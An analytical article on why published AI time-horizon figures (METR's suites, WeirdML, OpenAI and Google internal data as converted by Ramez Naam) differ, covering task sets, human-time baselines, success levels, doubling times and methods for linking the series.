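METR puts the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, while *WeirdML Time Horizons* puts it at nearly 38 hours. The model is the same, so the threefold difference must come from the tasks, the human times or chance. Other figures called time horizons differ by much more, and in some cases part of the difference is a real gap in what AI can do.

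### What the figures measure

OpenAI and Google have published success rates for work inside their companies. Ramez Naam's article *The Real World vs the Graphs* (also titled *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*) converts these rates into time horizons at 80% success.

| Measure | Tasks | Basis of the human hours | Success level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's TH1.1 suite | 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity | Times of professionals new to the project, with estimates for most of the longest tasks | 50% or 80% | 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 at 50% |
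| METR's cross-domain study | Visual computer use, among other fields | Human completion times | 50% | 40 to 100 times shorter than for software |
| WeirdML | 17 unusual machine learning problems | Four language models' estimates for a median AI researcher without AI help | 50% | 37.7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| OpenAI's internal data | Research tasks that staff gave to AI agents | Estimated hours of human work | 80%, in Naam's calculation | 16 minutes |
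| Google's internal data | Work inside the company | Hours of human work | 80%, in Naam's calculation | 9 minutes |

Time limits differ too. People had eight hours for METR's RE-Bench problems. WeirdML's imagined researcher can work for as long as necessary, but gets only five submissions, and each program must finish within two minutes on a particular graphics card. A limit on running time can lengthen a task, because the researcher may need extra time to make the program fast enough.

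The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also reports a time horizon for cyber tasks, based on how long a human expert would need to complete them. METR's suite includes cyber tasks, but the contractors who attempt them have less experience than those who attempt its software tasks. If the institute's experts are faster, the same model would get a shorter horizon from the institute than from METR. Measuring the difference would require timing both groups on the same tasks.

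METR's cross-domain study used one method for several fields, so differences between its results more likely reflect the models themselves. METR found fairly similar horizons for mathematics and software, and attributes the much shorter ones for visual computer use to weaknesses such as poor perception. METR also estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. On METR's original suite, the same model's horizon was 122 minutes, about 60 times as long. The largest difference METR found between contractors and maintainers was a factor of 18, so most of this gap is probably a real difference in ability.

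WeirdML's long horizons may have more to do with its standard, because nobody has timed people on its tasks and the times are instead estimated by four language models. Their estimates sometimes differed from each other by more than a factor of ten. The post's author also estimated times for three of the tasks before looking at the models' answers. His estimates were a third of the models' for the easiest pass mark and an eighth for the hardest. Adjusting all the estimates to match his makes the horizons roughly three to eight times shorter, which would put Opus 4.6 between 5 and 13 hours. That range includes METR's figure, but the author thinks the agreement is probably a coincidence.

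The choice of pass mark also affects WeirdML's results. The post scores each run as a pass or a failure at five marks, from 25% to 95%. GPT-5's horizon was shorter at the high marks than at the low ones, so an hour of human work didn't represent the same difficulty for AI at each mark. The author suggests this could be because reaching 95% on one task might take a clever idea, while reaching 50% on another takes a lot of routine code. Both could take a person equally long, but AI would have a much bigger advantage on the routine code.

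Changing only the success level can make an even larger difference. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR's original estimate of the model's time horizon was 27 minutes at 80% success and nearly 11 times as long at 50%. The ratio was four to six for the models in METR's first study, so no fixed factor converts results from one level to the other.

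### How new tasks changed METR's series

METR's own horizons rest on more than one standard. When METR replaced its original suite, TH1, with TH1.1 in January 2026, it added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the definition, the human time or both for another 53. The 102 unchanged tasks make up 60% of the old suite and 45% of the new one.

METR switched to different software for running the AI agents at the same time. To separate the two effects, it ran some models on both suites with both programs. Three models have a result for every combination, given here in minutes:

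| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, old software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The new software shortened o3's horizon by 17% on the old tasks but lengthened it by 3% on the new ones. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better with the old software on the old tasks, but an effect that nearly disappears when the tasks change can't explain much of the difference between TH1 and TH1.1. METR also attributes most of that difference to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

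The new suite made progress look faster because it shortened the horizons of older models, such as GPT-4, and lengthened those of recent ones, such as GPT-5. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied growth in a year from tenfold to seventeenfold. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so both versions of that trend use the same three early results.

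*METR Time Horizons* summarizes the new results as growth of about ten times a year, up from about three times a year before 2024. Tenfold yearly growth means doubling every 110 days, between METR's doubling times for models since 2023 and for models since 2024. Anyone quoting a growth rate therefore has to give the starting year as well as the suite.

The selection of models also changed, from 17 frontier models in METR's TH1 trend to 11 in its TH1.1 trend. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 have results on both suites, so comparing only those two removes this difference. Between them, the horizon doubled every 172 days on TH1 and every 151 days on TH1.1. That doubling time is 12% shorter on TH1.1, compared with 21% shorter in METR's trends since 2023. Two models give only a rough trend, but the comparison suggests that part of the apparent speed-up came from the change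 in models.

METR points out that the doubling time from the new suite, TH1.1, lies within the confidence interval from the old suite, TH1, but that this interval describes how much the result would vary with an entirely new set of tasks. About two-thirds of TH1.1 came from TH1 in some form, and shared tasks should keep the two results close, so staying within the interval was an easy test to pass.

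The November 2026 suite, TH2, is harder to link to its predecessor. METR's *February 2026 progress report* had already described TH1.1 as nearly saturated, and the tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added reach far beyond the old range. Short tasks that appear in both suites do little to link them for strong models, which pass most of those tasks. With a slope of 0.6, doubling a model's horizon from 12 hours to 24 raises its success rate on one-hour tasks only from 82% to 87%.

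Models tested on both suites provide a better link between them, particularly models with horizons of a few hours, because the old suite could still measure those well. Without such models, a reader can't tell whether a TH2 horizon of, say, 40 hours reflects progress over Opus 4.6's 12 hours or the change in tasks.

Some of METR's new results are not expressed in hours, so they cannot be linked on that scale. For the task of designing AI evaluations, Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These ratings only rank models and do not measure how far apart they are. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to verify.

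### Checking Naam's factors of 33 and 41

Naam calculates 80% horizons for OpenAI and Google from the companies' own data. The horizons projected from Epoch's index, at one doubling for every five points, are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

Naam's conversion is consistent with the other figures he gives. Multiplying 16 minutes by 33 gives a projected horizon of 8.8 hours for OpenAI, and 9 minutes by 41 gives 6.2 hours for Google. He puts METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview at four hours. OpenAI's projection is 1.1 doublings higher, or about six index points. At Epoch's rate of 14 points a year, that is five months of progress, which is a plausible gap between Mythos in the spring and OpenAI's models in the autumn.

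The rule also implies a growth rate close to METR's measured trend. At 14 points a year, with a doubling every five points, each doubling takes 4.3 months. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen faster, by 16.4 points a year, according to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At that rate, a doubling takes 3.7 months.

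If a doubling took four index points instead of five, OpenAI's factor would be 40, and if it took six, the factor would be 29. The factor is more sensitive to the four-hour starting point. Reasonable changes to METR's curve moved Opus 4.6's 80% horizon by a factor of two, and an error of that size for Mythos would put OpenAI's factor anywhere between 17 and 66. METR's old suite also can't confirm the projection, because even with a slope of 1, an 80% horizon of 8.8 hours implies a 50% horizon of 35 hours, more than twice the 16-hour limit of reliable measurement.

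A factor of 33 in hours corresponds to a smaller difference in success rates. With a slope of 0.6, a model with an 80% horizon of 8.8 hours would succeed in about 89% of attempts at tasks of two to four hours, whereas OpenAI's agents succeeded in 46%. That difference is still large enough to matter to anyone deciding whether to check an agent's work.

Part of the gap may come from differences in whose working hours the companies use. Naam accepts that an expert in the relevant field could be up to ten times faster than METR's task lengths imply, but argues that this is too small to explain a factor of 33. However, if OpenAI's estimates are for such experts, the full tenfold difference would reduce the gap to a factor of only 3.3.

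OpenAI's success rates also depend on which tasks its staff delegate. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, between August and October agents succeeded in 69% of communication tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. The same agents would have a combined rate of 56% if staff gave them equal numbers of both, but 48% if only a fifth were communication tasks.

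OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If staff now delegate harder tasks of the same estimated length, the success rates understate the agents' progress.

This affects Naam's other main claim, that the gap is growing because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. A rough check is possible by applying the earlier calculation for October to the rates that OpenAI gives for March as well:

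| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Slope | 1.0 | 0.66 | |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. The 80% horizon hardly grew, because the curve became flatter. Naam is right about the 80% level on this evidence, but it would be wrong to conclude that agents' progress on real work has been slow in general. The 80% figures here are also extrapolated to tasks much shorter than those in either band, whereas Naam used a longer series of monthly data.

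Commentators have drawn different conclusions from the gap. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reports disagreement about how to interpret OpenAI's weaker results on real work. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania uses Naam's chart to answer a critic who argued that extrapolating METR's horizon and Epoch's index points to very advanced AI soon. METR had conceded part of Naam's argument in January, when it said it is hard to make gradable tasks that don't overestimate how well models do in practice.

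There is probably a real gap in capability, since agents also did worse when METR judged the whole result in its follow-up work. But nobody knows yet how much of the factor of 33 comes from ability and how much from the difference in standards. Having METR's contractors time themselves on a sample of OpenAI's tasks would show how far the two kinds of hour differ. Running OpenAI's current agents on METR's new suite would replace the projection from Epoch's index with a measurement.

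### How to compare or link two horizons

1. For each horizon, write down the tasks, the people, the source of the task lengths, the tools and limits, the definition of success and the success level. If all of these match, compare the two numbers directly.
2. If only the success level differs, use each model's slope to recalculate both horizons at the same level.
3. If the human hours differ, look for tasks with a length under both standards and compare the lengths. A steady ratio can serve as a conversion factor. If the ratio changes with task length, the conversion has to change too.
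4. If the tasks differ, look for at least three models with both scores, spread across the range of interest. Use some of them to calculate the link and keep at least one to test it.
5. If an evaluator is about to replace its tasks, it should run the same models on both versions and publish both scores. This has to happen before companies withdraw the older models.
6. If no link is possible, compare only rankings or growth rates within each series, since growth rates are steadier than the horizons themselves.

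Tasks shared by two studies show how one group's hours convert into the other's. A single conversion factor may not be enough. In METR's comparison with SWE-bench Verified, for example, the annotators' estimates were far too short only for the easy issues. Results from shared models link the studies' final horizons but don't explain why the horizons differ, so the link can fail for a new model with unusual strengths.

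### Linking METR and WeirdML

METR and WeirdML both use a 50% success level, but their tasks differ, and METR has not timed its contractors on WeirdML problems. Their results can therefore be compared only through models tested on both.

| Model | WeirdML horizon | METR horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 24 minutes | about 3.5 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-5 | 14.5 hours | 3.6 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.7 hours | 12 hours | 3.1 |

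The ratio falls as the models improve, so dividing every WeirdML horizon by the same number won't work. A straight line between the logarithms of the horizons allows for this. Drawing it through the results for GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 gives

METR horizon = 12 hours × (WeirdML horizon / 37.7 hours)^1.17

GPT-5 wasn't used to calculate the line, so its result can be used to check it. The formula gives 3.9 hours for GPT-5, compared with METR's 3.6. The close agreement is partly luck, since METR's interval for GPT-5 ran from about two hours to eight. WeirdML and METR also tested different versions of GPT-4. WeirdML used the one from June 2023, while METR used those from March and November of that year. METR's result for GPT-5 also predates the correction it made to its curves in March.

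The formula does less well on a similar case. o3-pro's horizon on WeirdML was 11.8 hours, which the formula converts to 3.1 hours. METR measured the ordinary o3 at 2.0 hours. The pro version uses more compute and should do better, but nobody knows whether its horizon on METR's tasks would be 50% longer.

The link also becomes very uncertain beyond Opus 4.6. If a new model reached 75 hours on WeirdML, the formula would give it about 27 hours on METR's scale. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and redrawing the line through either end of that range would change the estimate to 11 or 190 hours. The formula is therefore good enough to show that WeirdML's higher figures don't reflect more capable AI, but too uncertain to estimate METR horizons for the newest models.

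### What to publish with a time horizon

To reuse a study's unit, other researchers need enough detail to recruit similar people and give them the same work. WeirdML provides that detail, although its times are only estimates. Its published prompt describes a median AI researcher who works alone, knows the standard software libraries, has internet access but no AI help, and has never seen the task. Someone could check the estimates by hiring such people and giving them the specified computer and the same five submissions.

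A study should also state how many task lengths come from timed attempts and how many from estimates, separately for short and long tasks. It should say how it averages several people's times, handles people who fail, and scores runs in which the AI cheats. Publishing the slope along with the horizon would let readers calculate the horizon at other success levels. When a company reports success rates for wide bands of task length, readers also need the typical length of the tasks in each band. OpenAI's 50% horizon in October would be 1.6 hours if its tasks all lay at the bottom of their bands and 3.1 hours if they all lay at the top.

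METR's results page links to its analysis code and raw data, which made ErnestScribbler's reanalysis possible. But METR keeps most of the tasks private, so outsiders can't time other people on them. The 28 public tasks from HCAST could partly make up for this. If an AI company timed its own engineers on those tasks under METR's rules, it could compare its engineers' hours with METR's without METR releasing anything else.
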